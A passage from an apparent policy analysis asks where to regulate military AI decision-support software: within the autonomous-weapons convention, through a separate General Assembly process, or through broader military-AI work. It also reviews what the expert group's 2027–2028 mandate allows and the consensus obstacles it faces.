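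The answers may allow a text that mixes binding and non-binding parts. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but is open to combining binding and political commitments, and Norway wants a mandate that allows prohibitions, regulations and guidelines together. Both were speaking about weapons, but the same structure could also cover decision support. A protocol could limit autonomous weapons and guidelines could set requirements for decision support, with one definition of human intervention for both.

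### Comparing the three options

| Option | Speed | Precision | Participation | Risk that decision support is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join the weapons talks | Slow, because any party can block the change | Good for software tied to a weapon, poor for the rest | 128 parties, including the main military powers | High, because weapons would take priority |
| Separate process | Quick to launch by vote, slow to produce rules | Best | Potentially every UN member, but the United States, Russia and Israel may resist | Low |
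| General work on military AI | Quickest | Poorest | Wide while the text stays vague | High, because no requirement would be specific to it |

A General Assembly vote can start a process quickly, but it can't make governments agree on how long a reviewer needs to check a target nomination. The Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI in December 2024, and 18 months later states had held only three days of informal exchanges. REAIM also moved quickly, producing 20 principles within three years of its first summit, but most of the governments at the 2026 summit did not sign them.

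On balance, a separate process within the Assembly's work on military AI seems the best place to address decision-support software, while autonomous weapons stay in the convention. It is the only option that could make software the main subject without letting a single government remove it from the agenda. The process could also begin with willing states, which could write the results into their national policies and purchase contracts without waiting for a treaty.

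The main drawback of negotiating outside the convention is that the United States and Israel might not take part. Both opposed even informal exchanges, and much of the public evidence about targeting software comes from their operations. Bringing decision support into the convention would keep both governments in the negotiations, but it would also give each a veto. A detailed standard that they reject could still matter to their allies, which have to decide whether to use target lists that American software produced.

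Many of the same governments work in each forum, which reduces the risk of contradictory rules. The Netherlands started the REAIM summits, chaired the expert group until 2026 and spoke on military AI in the First Committee in 2025, according to a United Nations transcript. Governments like this could propose the same definitions in each text, but they would have to do so deliberately, since the officials who handle weapons treaties may not be the ones who handle AI policy.

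### What the 2027–2028 mandate allows

The expert group can now draft a complete instrument. Thöni expects the discussions to clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can regulate. The group can return to subjects it failed to settle in September. It may make the most progress on the review of modified weapons, because that subject was named as unfinished work by both France, which would accept negotiations, and the United States, which opposes binding rules.

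Drafting will be harder while the legal form is undecided. Delegations could repeat the September dispute over "shall" and "should" in every paragraph until they know whether the text will be binding. They could draft each duty in plain terms and leave the choice of verb until 2028, although some governments may refuse to make a duty precise while it might still become binding.

The mandate covers decision-support software only when it is part of a weapon, for example when software ranks targets and sends them straight to a launcher without human approval. The words "other possible measures" do not clearly extend the mandate further, because the group's subject is still autonomous weapons. The group can still write measures on training and automation bias that armies could copy for their analysts.

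The parties could widen the subject, but only by consensus. In September Russia said that the Review Conference should take up new topics only if everyone already agreed to them, and it rejected a proposal to discuss explosive weapons in populated areas. Russia would probably treat decision support the same way. More modestly, the parties could use the subgroups that the United States suggested. A subgroup on how people work with targeting systems could study approval screens and review times as part of its work on weapons, and states could use its findings elsewhere.

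The group's recommendation on legal form will again need consensus in 2028. If the United States or Russia blocks a protocol, the instrument could remain voluntary guidance, or supporters could take the text to the General Assembly and negotiate a treaty there by vote. Stop Killer Robots had already identified the Assembly as an alternative before the November conference. The 163 votes in October make the threat of moving there more credible, though some of those states might not support negotiating outside the convention. If the group recommends a protocol, the parties need not wait for the next Review Conference to act, since they set the group's previous mandate at an ordinary meeting in 2023. The protocol would bind only the states that joined it.
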